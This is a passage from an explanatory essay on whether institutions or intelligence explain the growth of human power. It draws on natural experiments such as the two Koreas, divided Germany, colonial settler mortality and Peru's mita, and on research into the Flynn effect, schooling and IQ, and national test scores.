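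In a follow-up experiment by Shariff and Norenzayan, words such as "police" and "jury" increased giving about as much as the religious words had. If that result is reliable, large societies may not have needed gods to encourage generosity. But it came from the same kind of small study, so it is just as uncertain.

### Courts and watchmen

Large societies could also catch cheats themselves. Turchin and colleagues mention legal codes, courts and night watches. Their point is plausible, since a court could deter a thief who didn't fear any god. Some of the most trusting countries today, such as Denmark, are also among the least religious. Norenzayan accepts that good secular institutions can replace religion in deterring cheats, but thinks many societies needed religion until they had built those institutions.

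Early courts often relied on belief in gods. If a husband accused his wife of adultery but nobody had caught her in the act, Hammurabi's laws let her clear herself by swearing before a god. Such oaths helped courts settle cases without witnesses, but only if people were afraid to swear falsely. Where they were, the courts and belief in the gods were parts of one institution, so it makes little sense to credit one rather than the other.

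In their retracted letter, Whitehouse and colleagues argued that frequent, standardized rituals had given large populations a common identity, and dated these rituals to about 1,100 years before moralizing gods. The 1,100-year gap depends on the same faulty dates for the gods. They also acknowledged in the letter that their tests of whether rituals made societies more complex were inconclusive.

### How much of the growth could gods explain?

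The timing of their spread limits how much of the growth in human power moralizing religions can explain. Christianity and Islam spread across much of the world between 1 CE and 1700, but Western energy use per person hardly grew in that period. By the time growth took off, these religions had been in place for centuries. They may have helped make industrial society possible, but something else must have changed to start it.

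Their contribution to earlier growth is harder to rule out, especially if broad supernatural punishment is older than writing. Even so, it probably mattered more for competition between states than for humanity's total power. In the earlier example of a kingdom with 20,000 soldiers, half of a 10 per cent tax on the harvest went to officials, priests and craftsmen. If fear of a god let the king save a quarter of that half, he could keep 5,000 more soldiers. That would make his army a quarter larger, which might well decide a war, but it would redirect only 1.25 per cent of the harvest without increasing it.

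## What happens when similar people live under different institutions?

Officials, writing, iron weapons and moralizing gods often appeared within a few centuries of one another, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered, even by comparing hundreds of past societies. Researchers can get around this problem with natural experiments, in which an accident of history, such as where a boundary was drawn, puts similar people under different institutions. They then compare what became of each group.

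### What has to be equal

In an ordinary experiment, the experimenter can assign treatments by coin toss. A natural experiment needs an accident that assigns them as if at random. In *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) explain that the political system people live under must therefore be unrelated to anything else about them that might affect the outcome.

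This comparison can fail because the border follows an older difference, so the two groups were never alike. A war or a large amount of foreign aid may also affect only one side. People may also move across the border afterwards, and migrants are rarely typical. Suppose ten people live on each side of a new border and produce 100 each on average, and then two people who produce 150 each cross over. The side they left now averages 87.5 and the side they joined about 108, a gap of 24 per cent, although nobody's productivity has changed.

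Even a clean comparison usually involves several institutions. Two countries may differ in their property laws, schools, courts and foreign allies at once.

### The two Koreas

Koreans had lived in a single kingdom for nearly a thousand years before Japan annexed it in 1910. When Japan surrendered in August 1945, two American officers with a small map picked the 38th parallel as the boundary between the Soviet and American occupation zones. The line cut through several provinces. The north had most of the heavy industry and generating capacity that the Japanese had built, while the south had more people and better farmland. The war of 1950 to 1953 wrecked both halves.

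The North seems to have started out better off. Adult height partly reflects how well people ate as children. *Height and living standards in North Korea, 1930s–1980s* (Pak, Schwekendiek and Kim, 2011) compared the heights of 6,512 refugees from the North with those of South Koreans. Northerners born before the division were taller than Southerners of the same age, but every later generation of Northerners was shorter than Southerners of the same age. According to *North Korea*, an OECD working paper, the North industrialised rapidly after the war but couldn't keep it up beyond the mid-1960s, and the South then pulled far ahead.

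South Korea's central bank estimates that income per person in 2025 was 1.873 million won (about $1,300) in the North and 52.57 million won (about $36,600) in the South, or 28 times as much, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *North Korean Economy Sees 3% Growth for Third Consecutive Year*. The Korea Times (2026) gives the North's total income as roughly $34 billion, or 1.8 per cent of the South's.

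The central bank values Northern output using Southern prices, and the North hasn't published regular national accounts since the 1960s, so the estimate could be badly wrong. But even if the true figure for the North were three times the estimate, Southerners would still be about nine times as rich.

Randall Jones reports in *Arms Sales to Russia and Trade With China Drive North Korea's Economic Recovery* that South Koreans also live ten years longer than North Koreans, who use less than 7 per cent as much electricity per person. Night-time satellite photographs show the North almost entirely dark outside Pyongyang. Jesús Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues used the brightness of its lights to estimate that around 60 per cent of North Koreans lived in extreme poverty in 2018, though brightness also depends on where the government sends electricity.

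The height gap has lasted too. Male North Korean refugees under 30 average 165 centimetres, compared with 174.4 for 18-year-old South Koreans, according to The Korea Daily's *Footage of North’s troops in Russia spark concerns about malnourishment*. These figures probably overstate the difference between the two countries, because most refugees come from poor provinces near the Chinese border.

Korea has been divided for about eighty years, or three generations, which is far too short for inherited capacity to have changed enough to produce the gap between North and South. Foreign help and trade are a more plausible alternative to institutions as an explanation. South Korea had American aid and access to rich markets, while North Korea lost Soviet support around 1990 and has faced its toughest sanctions only since 2017. These differences widened the gap, but the South was already ahead before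 the North lost Soviet support.

It is less clear which institutions made the difference. *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues, 2004) points out that dictators ran both North and South Korea until 1980. On a scale from 1 to 7 of how much other bodies could restrain the ruler, the North averaged 1.71 between 1950 and 1980 and the South 2.16. Yet by 1980 income per person had reached $1,589 in the South and $768 in the North. The South's dictators had chosen private property and markets, and democracy came after the growth.

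Glaeser and his co-authors conclude that good policies, not institutions, made South Korea richer. The dispute is partly about definitions, since they count only lasting constraints on rulers as institutions. Under a wider definition, private ownership and central planning are also institutions, whoever chose them. The Korean comparison is then strong evidence that economic institutions matter, but weak evidence that democracy was needed to start the growth.

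South Korea also grew by adopting steelmaking, shipbuilding and electronics technologies developed elsewhere. In 1700 no set of laws could have made one half of Korea 28 times richer than the other, because there was so little technology to adopt. From this comparison we can learn how much institutions affect a country's use of existing knowledge, but much less about how that knowledge arose.

North Korea, the poorer of the two Koreas, has nuclear weapons. It first tested one in 2006, while the South has none and relies on American protection. If the North spends a quarter of its income on its forces, as some outside estimates suggest, that is about $8.5 billion a year, or around a fifth of the South's military budget. But its government has put nuclear weapons ahead of almost everything else, and Jones quotes Kim Jong Un defending that priority in March 2026. A few warheads can deter much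 richer enemies, so a country can fall far behind in energy and wealth and still have great coercive power, at least for defending itself.

### Germany before and after the Wall

The division of Germany looks like a second experiment of the same kind, but the border was much less of an accident. The Allies agreed on it in September 1944, and they followed the existing boundaries of German states and Prussian provinces. Becker and colleagues used records from before the war to compare the counties that ended up on each side:

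| Before the war | Future West | Future East |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-collar share of the labour force, 1925 | 35.6% | 47.4% |
| Communist vote, December 1924 | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| Vote for all left-wing parties, December 1924 | 25.4% | 40.6% |
| Protestants, 1925 | 49% | 91% |

Even among the 59 counties that touched the later border, the blue-collar share was 7.3 percentage points higher on the eastern side, so distance doesn't explain the difference.

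The two sides then had different occupiers. The Soviet Union took 1,065 marks per person in reparations from its zone, compared with 23 in the West, and dismantled many factories. By 1948 the East had only 69 per cent of its 1936 industrial capital, while the West had slightly more than before. Finally, about a fifth of the East's people left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Many were professionals or business owners, and they were better educated than the West Germans they joined.

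Income per person was similar in the two regions before the war. By the time the communist government collapsed, output per person in the East was less than half the Western level, though output is hard to measure in an economy without market prices.

A rough calculation suggests that the bad start can't account for most of this. If the fifth who left would have been 50 per cent more productive than average, their departure lowered average productivity by 12.5 per cent. If output rises with the cube root of capital, a common rule of thumb, losing 31 per cent of the capital and never replacing it lowers output by another 12 per cent. Together these would leave the East at a little over three quarters of its old level relative to the West. Forty years was long enough to rebuild factories, so the calculation overstates the effect of the bad start. Most of the gap probably came from the economic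 system.

The older differences matter more for claims about what communism did to people's attitudes. East Germans were less likely to be self-employed after reunification, for example, but the share of self-employed people in the region was already 8.4 percentage points lower in 1925.

East Germany's experience after 1990 suggests that changing the laws is not enough. The East got West Germany's constitution, courts and currency almost overnight, along with enormous subsidies. Life expectancy soon caught up with the West's, but the economy stopped converging after an early surge. Possible reasons include habits formed under communism and mistakes in the transition, such as exchanging East German marks for West German ones at one to one.

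### Colonies where settlers died

Korea and Germany provide only two pairs to compare. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, looked for an accident that had affected dozens of countries and found one in disease.

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), argued that Europeans settled in large numbers where they could expect to survive, as in New Zealand, and demanded secure property and limits on government. The colonial powers set up states to extract wealth in places where malaria and yellow fever killed settlers, such as the Congo. Both kinds of institution outlasted independence. If this is right, the death rates of early settlers can serve as an instrument, meaning something that affects institutions but has no other effect on income today. Researchers can then estimate how institutions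 affect income using only the institutional differences that trace back to those deaths, because countries' later wealth can't have caused them.

Acemoglu and colleagues addressed the objection that malaria also makes people poor directly by arguing that adults who grew up with these diseases had considerable immunity. British soldiers in Bengal and Madras died at a rate of 70 to 170 per thousand a year, compared with 11 to 13 for local soldiers serving with them. They estimated that giving Nigeria institutions as good as Chile's would eventually make it as much as seven times richer. The actual income gap between the two countries was elevenfold. In the working-paper version, they attributed about three quarters of the income gaps between former colonies to institutions.

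The weak point is the death rates. Albouy (2008), in a critique also titled *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, found that 36 of the 64 countries had rates taken from elsewhere. The original study used figures from French campaigns in western Mali for seven countries, including Angola and Uganda. Its rate for Mali itself was 2,940 deaths per thousand a year, which it got by scaling up to a full year an epidemic that killed 49 per cent of a small force in two months. The rates for 16 Latin American countries were based on the deaths of 19 bishops, multiplied by 4.25.

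Some of the errors also favoured the theory. Soldiers on campaign die of disease far more often than soldiers in barracks, and the original study used campaign rates more often for countries that are now poor. When Albouy dropped the borrowed rates and allowed for this difference, the link between deaths and institutions almost disappeared.

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011), in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, replied that limiting the influence of extreme death rates strengthens their result, and that Albouy had thrown out more than half of the sample and labelled campaigns inconsistently. Limiting the extremes is a good answer to the case of Mali, but the remaining data are still thin, so the estimate of sevenfold growth for Nigeria deserves little confidence.

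More accurate death rates wouldn't show what the settlers brought with them. Glaeser and colleagues argue that it may have been their human capital, meaning education and skills. They found that settler deaths and the other historical instruments predict schooling, in 1900 and today, even better than they predict institutions. They also doubt the usual measure of institutions, a rating of how likely a government is to seize investors' property. In 1984 this rating placed the Soviet Union among the ten safest countries.

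On this reading, the difference comes from developed ability, but the schools that develop it are themselves institutions, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Human capital explains the gap between North and South Korea less well, because both governments expanded schooling quickly after the war. The North claims that practically everyone can read, yet its people remain very poor.

### Two old borders

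Borders inside a country allow a closer comparison, because people on both sides now have the same government. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) studies a system of forced labour that Spain imposed in 1573 and abolished in 1812. More than 200 communities had to send a seventh of their men at a time to the silver and mercury mines, while communities across the boundary sent none.

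Dell compared districts close to the boundary of the old forced-labour zone, where climate and soil can't easily explain a sudden jump in living standards. She left out the stretches that follow a steep mountain edge, because altitude and ethnic make-up change there too. On the remaining stretch, tax records from just before 1573 show no difference between the two sides. Today, households inside the old zone consume about 25 per cent less, and the share of children with stunted growth is about 6 percentage points higher.

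Dell attributes the lasting effect to differences in land ownership. Spain discouraged large private estates inside the zone to keep workers for the mines. Outside it, estate owners had secure title to their land and enough political influence to get roads built, which small farmers still use. Inside the zone, Peru's government abolished communal ownership soon after independence but didn't give peasants enforceable titles, and land seizures and rebellions followed. Dell doesn't claim that the landowners meant to help anybody, but they happened to protect people from a state that was worse.

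In Vietnam the institutions were more benign. *The Historical State, Local Collective Action, and Economic Development in Vietnam* (Dell, Lane and Querubin, 2018) examines a boundary in the south. To the east, the Vietnamese state of Dai Viet organised the land into villages in 1698. Each village elected a council and had to meet a quota of taxes and soldiers, so villagers had to cooperate. The land to the west had belonged to the Khmer empire, where peasants paid tribute to a local patron. The Vietnamese village system reached it only in the early nineteenth century, a few decades before French rule.

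Households on the eastern side now consume about a third more than those on the western side. France, South Vietnam and the present communist state have each governed both sides since, so Dell and colleagues think habits of cooperation outlasted the original institutions. Between 1969 and 1973, people in the east were nearly twice as likely to take part in local civic organisations. A smaller share of land in the east has a formal title, which suggests that villages can protect property well enough without formal titles.

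Neighbouring places resemble each other for many reasons, and Morgan Kelly showed in 2019 that randomly generated maps can often "predict" modern incomes about as well as a historical institution does. Comparing places close to a boundary between institutions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Migration could also bias the comparison. Some men fled the Peruvian labour draft, and they may have differed from those who stayed.

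The differences of a quarter or a third are far smaller than the 28-fold gap between the Koreas. People on both sides of the old borders now share a currency, national laws and imported technology, so these studies measure only what is left of an institution's effect centuries later, not how much difference it made while it was in force.

### One people on many islands

Spain and Dai Viet imposed their institutions from outside, but in Polynesia people with a common origin developed different ones themselves. Their ancestors had settled Tonga and Samoa by about 800 BCE, and later generations reached Hawaii, Easter Island and New Zealand between roughly 1000 and 1300 CE. The archaeologist Patrick Kirch and others have worked out from related words in Polynesian languages and from buried houses that the early Polynesians already had hereditary chiefs, along with taro, yams and pigs.

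Hawaii has large, warm islands with streams for irrigating taro. When Europeans arrived in 1778, it had several hundred thousand people under powerful chiefs, who controlled the land and collected tribute through officials. The Moriori, at the other extreme, lived on the Chatham Islands, some 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. They descended from Polynesians who had come from New Zealand, probably around 1500. The islands were too cold for the settlers' tropical crops, so they went back to foraging. The Moriori numbered about 2,000 and had no powerful chiefs, and by custom they stopped any fight as soon as someone drew blood.

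Polynesian societies grew very different within a few centuries, which is too short a time for natural selection to explain the differences. Polynesia is therefore good evidence that people with the same inherited capacity can have very different amounts of power. It is a poor test of institutions as a separate cause, because the islands also differed greatly in size, soil and climate. Jared Diamond uses the same history to support his view that institutions followed from geography.

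In 1835 about 900 Māori sailed to the Chathams on a European ship, bringing guns. Other tribes with muskets had driven them from their land. The Moriori outnumbered them, but decided in council to keep their law against killing and to offer to share the islands. The invaders killed some 300 Moriori and enslaved the rest. By 1862 only about 100 Moriori were left, though their descendants live on the islands today.

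The Māori and the Moriori shared most of their ancestors. The Māori had European guns, a European ship and long practice in fighting as organised groups. The Moriori law had kept the peace for generations among people who all accepted it, but it gave them no protection against outsiders who rejected it.

### The conquests of Mexico and Peru

Small Spanish expeditions brought down the two largest states in the Americas within a few years of landing. The usual explanations are steel and horses, smallpox, native allies, and better organisation. All of these were involved, but not equally at each stage, so the main battles allow a rough comparison:

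| Event | Spaniards | Local allies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aztec capital, June 1520 | Over 1,000 | A few thousand | Driven out, with hundreds killed |
| Aztec capital, May to August 1521 | About 900 | Tens of thousands | City taken |
| Cajamarca, Peru, November 1532 | 168 | Few or none | Inca ruler captured |
| Siege of Cuzco, 1536–37 | Under 200 | Some thousands | City held |

Hernán Cortés lost to the Aztecs in 1520 and beat them in 1521 with fewer Spaniards and much the same weapons. By then tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities had joined him, and smallpox had killed a large part of the Aztec capital's population, including the new emperor. The epidemic also killed many Tlaxcalans, so disease alone doesn't explain why their side won. Steel and horses made a few hundred Spaniards valuable to their allies, but the Spaniards couldn't take the city by themselves.

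At Cajamarca, Francisco Pizarro had almost no help. His men hid around a square, then charged when the Inca ruler Atahualpa came in with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards killed great numbers of them without losing a man. Weapons mattered far more here, but surprise mattered too. An epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed the previous ruler a few years earlier, and Atahualpa had only just won the civil war that followed. Many on the losing side then helped the Spaniards.

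Spanish organisation helped most over long distances. Ships could bring more men, horses and gunpowder from the Caribbean, so a defeat in Mexico didn't end the war, while the Aztecs could not attack Cuba. Investors paid for the expeditions in return for a share of the plunder, and later captains learned from written reports that seizing a ruler could work.

The organisation of the defeated empires may have mattered as much. The Aztecs usually left conquered rulers in place and demanded tribute, so subject peoples had both grievances and their own armies. The Inca governed more directly, and for months after Atahualpa's capture his officials kept obeying his orders, including orders to collect gold for his ransom. The Spaniards could take over a system that already sent labour and tribute to one centre.

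The Mapuche of southern Chile had no emperor to capture and no central treasury. They faced the same weapons and diseases as the Aztecs and Incas, but learned to fight on horseback and stayed independent until the 1880s. Their forests were harder to fight in, and Spain had less to gain there than in Mexico or Peru. But Spain tried to conquer them for half a century and lost two governors in battle.

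## Do institutions make individual minds more capable?

North and South Koreans inherited much the same mental capacity but may differ in developed ability, because governments help decide who goes to school, how well children eat and what work adults do. If institutions raise developed ability, part of their effect on human power comes from making people more capable.

### A century of rising scores

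Psychologists score an IQ test so that the average is 100 and about two thirds of people get between 85 and 115. They have to reset the scale every couple of decades because scores keep rising. Researchers call this rise the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. They detect it by giving the same people an old and a new version of a test, or by giving the same test to people born in different years.

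Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, pooled 271 samples from 31 countries, covering almost four million people tested between 1909 and 2013. Overall scores rose by 0.28 points a year, or 28 over a century. Scores for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems such as completing a pattern of shapes, rose fastest, by 0.41 points a year. Spatial scores rose by 0.30, and scores for crystallized intelligence, such as vocabulary and general knowledge, by 0.21. Adults gained more than children, and the gains have slowed in recent decades.

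The Flynn effect raised IQ scores by about as many points in ten years as the rough estimate from ancient DNA implied for ten thousand years, and genes can't change that fast.

Taken literally, the figures also imply that the average person of 1909 would score about 72 today, close to the traditional cut-off of 70 for intellectual disability. It is hard to believe that a population that built the first aeroplanes and ran the railways was, on average, close to intellectually disabled. The tests must partly measure something narrower than the ability to cope with life, and that narrower ability has improved a great deal.

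Longer schooling, better food, less disease and more demanding jobs are plausible causes of the gains in intelligence test scores. The University of Vienna's *Changing intelligence test performance* reports that the gains in Europe were smaller during the Second World War, as we would expect if living conditions matter.

### Brothers born years apart

In several rich countries, IQ scores have stopped rising or begun to fall. Some researchers attributed this to genes, suggesting that less able people were having more children. Bratsberg and Rogeberg tested this explanation in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), using the scores of Norwegian military conscripts born between 1962 and 1991.

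Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, compared brothers with the same mother and father. Scores rose and later fell from older to younger brothers, just as they did in the country as a whole, with the decline beginning among men born after 1975. If less able families had more children, that could lower the national average, but it would not produce a decline within families, because a younger brother is no more likely than an older one to inherit any particular gene. Bratsberg and Rogeberg also found that less able men were having fewer children than others.

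This is strong evidence that something about growing up in Norway changed, though Bratsberg and Rogeberg don't know what it was. Arithmetic and vocabulary scores fell especially sharply. According to research described in *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a 2026 review, arithmetic scores fell because people rely on digital tools for sums, and vocabulary scores fell because the tests are full of outdated words. If that is right, young Norwegians may have lost some skills they no longer needed.

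Recent studies don't support a general decline. In *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*, Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues (2025) examined 204 Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers tested between 1992 and 2016. Average scores rose on all twelve parts of the test from 1992 to 2007. On the three parts still in use in 2016, scores for verbal fluency and memory for digits rose over the whole period, while scores for verbal analogies fell. The sample is small and highly selected, and one result, a rise of 2.4 points a year in verbal arithmetic, is implausibly large for a whole population.

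### What a year of school adds

People who stay at school longer do better on IQ tests, but this could be because able children stay longer. A Norwegian reform provided a way to separate the effect of schooling from that of ability. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and municipalities made the change in different years. Brinch and Galloway (2012), in *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores*, used the military test results of 107,223 men born between 1950 and 1958. They compared the change in scores in municipalities that had just adopted the reform with the change elsewhere over the same years.

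The reform raised the average score by 0.60 points. It raised average schooling by only 0.163 years, because many boys already stayed on past the old minimum. If extra schooling produced the whole gain, a full year was worth

0.60 / 0.163 ≈ 3.7 IQ points

with a margin of error of nearly two points either way. Brinch and Galloway checked whether scores also jumped two years before or after the real date of the reform, and found no such jump. But the reform standardized the curriculum as well as lengthening schooling, so better lessons may have produced some of the gain. Norwegian scores rose by about 1.6 points over these nine years of births, and the reform accounts for over a third of that.

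Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 results covering 615,812 people. They included three kinds of study:

| How the study isolates the effect of schooling | People | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|---|
| Allows for each person's score at an earlier age | 51,645 | 1.2 |
| Uses a change in the law on schooling | 456,963 | 2.1 |
| Compares children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 107,204 | 5.2 |

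The 5.2 figure deserves the least weight as a measure of lasting ability because it comes from studies that tested children of about ten. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies of this kind that followed the children to see whether the advantage lasted. The other two kinds of study tested adults, many of them decades after they had left school. In the first kind, the benefit was smaller in older people but still detectable in those in their eighties.

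If average schooling increased from six years to twelve and each added year raised scores by one or two points, the total gain would be 6 to 12 points, a large part of a 28-point rise but less than half. This calculation assumes that the twelfth year of school adds as much as the seventh, which no rigorous study has tested.

### General ability or tested skills?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call whatever the tests have in common general ability, or *g*. If *g* had risen, scores should have improved most on the parts of a test that depend on it most. If they haven't, people may only have become better at particular tasks.

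Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, studied 1,187 American twins tested repeatedly between the ages of 7 and 15, from 1957 to 1999. Scores rose, but the gains did not closely follow *g*. Puzzles and other tasks that need few words improved more than their dependence on *g* would predict, and verbal tasks improved less than theirs would predict. Gains were larger on the non-verbal tasks when the researchers compared versions of the test, but slightly larger on the verbal tasks when they compared children born at different times.

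Specialisation might explain some of this. As people concentrate on the skills they each need, the average on each skill could rise while the skills become less closely connected. Oberleiter and colleagues describe an earlier study that found this pattern in the Austrian population, where the connection weakened by up to 7 per cent. They found no such weakening among the pilots and controllers.

The evidence on schooling is mixed too. *The Effect of Schooling on Cognitive Skills* (Carlsson, Dahl and Rooth, 2012) used the nearly random dates on which the Swedish military tested young men to measure the effect of extra school days. Ten more days of school raised scores on vocabulary and technical comprehension by about 1 per cent of a standard deviation, or nearly three IQ points for a school year of 180 days. Scores on spatial and logic tests did not rise. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, however,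 found that changes in schooling laws raised fluid intelligence scores by about 2.3 points for each extra year of school. The results may differ because a few more days of lessons at 18 do less for reasoning than an extra year at 14.

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob couldn't test whether *g* had risen, because most of the studies reported only scores on separate tests. They also knew of no study that had established whether the points people gain from schooling improve their health or work. A 28-point rise in scores therefore doesn't show an equal rise in what people can do.

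But a skill doesn't have to be general to add to human power. Adam Smith's young nail makers were far more productive than a blacksmith because of one narrow skill. A country with millions of people who can read a diagram or follow written instructions can run factories and offices it otherwise couldn't, whether or not its people have more *g*.

### Tests for people who never went to school

The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria studied villagers in Uzbekistan in 1931 and 1932, as the government was bringing in schools and collective farms. He told them that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. Many who had never been to school declined to answer, saying that they had never been to Novaya Zemlya or that he should ask someone who had. When he showed them a hammer, a saw, an axe and a log and asked which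 didn't belong, they often said that all four belonged together, because the tools were useless without wood. People with even a year or two of schooling usually gave the answers he expected.

Luria concluded that social change had altered how people reason. But the schooled villagers had also joined collective farms, where they had to plan work with strangers. The unschooled villagers may have been wary of an official visitor asking odd questions while the state was seizing land. Refusing to draw conclusions about bears they had never seen was also sensible. Later researchers found that many unschooled people could solve such puzzles when they heard them as stories about an imaginary world.

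Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole tried to separate the effects of literacy from those of school. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), they studied the Vai of Liberia, who have had their own script since the early nineteenth century. Some learned this script from friends and relatives and used it mostly for letters and personal records. Others learned to read Arabic in Quranic schools or English in government schools, and some couldn't read at all.

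In general, people who could read the Vai script reasoned no better than people who couldn't read, which is evidence that literacy itself doesn't make people think more abstractly. Vai readers did better on a few tasks close to what they used the script for, such as explaining a game clearly to someone who had never seen it. Quranic students were better at remembering words in order, which they practised by memorising scripture. English schooling had the broadest effects, particularly on how well people could explain their reasoning. So what people do with writing, and how they learn it, matters more than whether they can read.

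The largest differences appear on tests that psychologists had assumed to be universal. Executive function is the ability to control your attention and actions, such as by switching from one rule to another. In *The cultural construction of “executive function”*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave standard tests of it to 283 children and teenagers from Britain, from Tsimane villages in Bolivia with limited schooling, and from the Kunene region on the border of Namibia and Angola. In Kunene, some had good schools and others had never been to school.

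In one test, a child sorts cards by colour and then has to sort the same cards by shape. British children nearly all manage this by the age of five. Among those over ten, the share who kept sorting by the first rule was:

- none in Britain
- 1 of 41 (2 per cent) of the schooled children in Kunene
- 6 of 31 (19 per cent) in Bolivia
- 7 of 20 (35 per cent) of the unschooled children in Kunene

In another test, children had to repeat a list of words. Although the British children were the youngest group, over a third of them remembered more than four words, compared with 7 of the 207 other children. Half of the Bolivian children couldn't repeat even two words in reverse order, despite hearing the instructions up to four times.

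Kroupin and colleagues think it absurd to conclude that these older children have less mature brains than British five-year-olds. Ten-year-olds in rural Kunene look after livestock and younger siblings. The researchers imagine a herder from the region who becomes a psychologist and tests children in Boston by having them guide goats across a day's pasture. The Boston children would do very badly. Standard tests favour people who are used to following arbitrary rules about things of no practical importance, as children do for much of their time at school.

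The comparison can't prove that school caused the difference, because nobody assigned children to schools at random. Poor nutrition could also contribute, and the British children came from families who had volunteered for a science event at a university. The contrast between schooled and unschooled children in Kunene is more convincing, since they came from the same closely related peoples.

The tests do measure something useful within each group. In *Standard EF tasks can still have predictive validity within diverse cultural contexts*, Niebaum (2026) reanalyzed the data and found that schooled children who did better on the tests also tended to be better at reading and maths. Many of these links remained after he allowed for years in school. In *Reply to Mazzaferro et al. and Niebaum*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2026) accept this result but point out that maths and card sorting both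 require children to manipulate arbitrary rules. A test can therefore predict which children in a village will do well at school and still be useless for comparing the inherited capacity of villagers and Londoners.

### Do high scores make nations rich?

The economist Garett Jones argued in *Hive Mind* (2015) that a country's average test score matters far more to its prosperity than a person's own score matters to their pay. One extra IQ point goes with about 1 per cent higher pay for an individual, while one extra point in a country's average goes with roughly 6 per cent higher income per person. On those figures, a ten-point advantage would mean 10 per cent higher pay for a person and nearly 80 per cent higher income per person for a country. Jones suggested that people with higher scores tend to save more, cooperate better and vote for better policies, which benefits everyone around them.

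Some of this is plausible, but the sixfold difference could also arise because wealth raises scores. Suppose children in a rich country spend seven more years at school than children in a poor one. At two points a year, the extra schooling alone would create a gap of 14 points. Applying Jones's 6 per cent to that gap would suggest that higher scores had made the rich country 2.3 times as rich as the poor one, even if its wealth had come first and paid for the schools.

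The older data are also very poor. Much of the research used national IQ averages that Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen published in 2002. They had test results for only 81 countries and estimated the averages for more than a hundred others from neighbouring countries' averages. Their figure for Equatorial Guinea came from children in a Spanish institution for the developmentally disabled. In 2010, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues found that Lynn had left out many samples with higher scores from his figures for sub-Saharan Africa.

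Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann used better evidence, the scores from international school tests in maths and science. They found that these scores predicted economic growth across 50 countries between 1960 and 2000 much better than years of schooling did. Many of the tests took place late in that period, so growth could have improved the schools. But they found that immigrants to the United States earned more if they had gone to school in a high-scoring country. Immigrants from the same countries who had gone to American schools did not have this advantage. This suggests that the skills are valuable and that people learn them at school.

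It doesn't follow that test scores explain most of the differences between rich and poor countries. At 6 per cent a point, South Korea's average score would have to be 57 points higher than North Korea's, or nearly four standard deviations, to make it 28 times as rich. China's economy began to grow rapidly soon after the government let farmers sell part of their crops in the late 1970s, long before a new generation could have grown up with better schooling. Chinese workers may already have had skills they couldn't fully use under the old rules. Norway kept getting richer while its conscripts' scores fell, although oil helped.

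### Schools came late

Causation probably runs both ways. In an invented example, suppose that one more year of schooling raises a country's output by 8 per cent, and that an 8 per cent rise in output pays for another 0.4 years of schooling. That raises output by a further 3.2 per cent, which pays for 0.16 more years, and so on. The first year eventually leads to

1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67 years

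of extra schooling and about 13 per cent more output. An economist could credit the gain to the schools, to the abler workers or to the taxes that paid the teachers, but it depended on all three. Inherited capacity stays the same throughout.

This loop can't have produced most of the growth since the ice age, because very few people went to school until recently. Perhaps one adult in eight could read in about 1820, when the world already had about a billion people, more than 200 times as many as in 10,000 BCE. England made school compulsory only in 1880, more than a century and a half after its first steam engines. In about 1800, roughly 60 per cent of English men and 40 per cent of English women could sign their names when they married, and signing is a very low standard of literacy.

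Institutions trained some people intensively long before there were schools for everyone. A Mesopotamian temple needed only a few scribes who could do the arithmetic, and English workshops taught skilled trades through apprenticeships. A few highly trained people can make a whole society more powerful without raising its average ability much.

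## Does the record separate power from intelligence, or show intelligence working through institutions?

Inherited capacity changed little while human power grew thousands of times over, and mass schooling came too late to explain most of the growth. Intelligence could still have played a large part in that growth, as a simple equation shows.

### An equation with a missing number

Write power as

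P = N^a × I^b × K

N is the number of people, I is their average intelligence (here, inherited capacity), and K is everything else, mainly knowledge and institutions. The exponent a sets how strongly power responds to population, and b sets how strongly it responds to intelligence. If b is zero, intelligence has no direct effect on power.

Suppose we measure P by energy use and set a to 1, so that twice as many people with the same K use twice as much energy. Since 10,000 BCE, population has grown about 1,860-fold and energy use per person tenfold. If I stayed the same, then so did I^b, whatever b is, and it cancels out when we divide today's power by the power of 10,000 BCE:

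growth in P = 1,860 × 1 × 10 = 18,600

K must therefore have grown tenfold. But suppose that I now doubled while N and K stayed the same:

| | b = 0.1 | b = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in power since 10,000 BCE | 18,600-fold | 18,600-fold |
| Effect of doubling I today | 7 per cent more power | 32 times the power |

Both values of b fit the Holocene perfectly, so we can't use it to choose between them.

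The Holocene does rule out extreme values of b if intelligence, I, changed a little. Suppose intelligence rose by 3 per cent, loosely matching the three IQ points that the ancient DNA might imply. For this to explain the tenfold growth in energy per person, b would have to be about 78. With b at 5, it would explain a rise of only 16 per cent.

Doubling I also has no fixed meaning, because IQ ranks people against one another and has no true zero. Someone who scores 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. We would have to define doubling by a task, such as solving the same problems in half the time.

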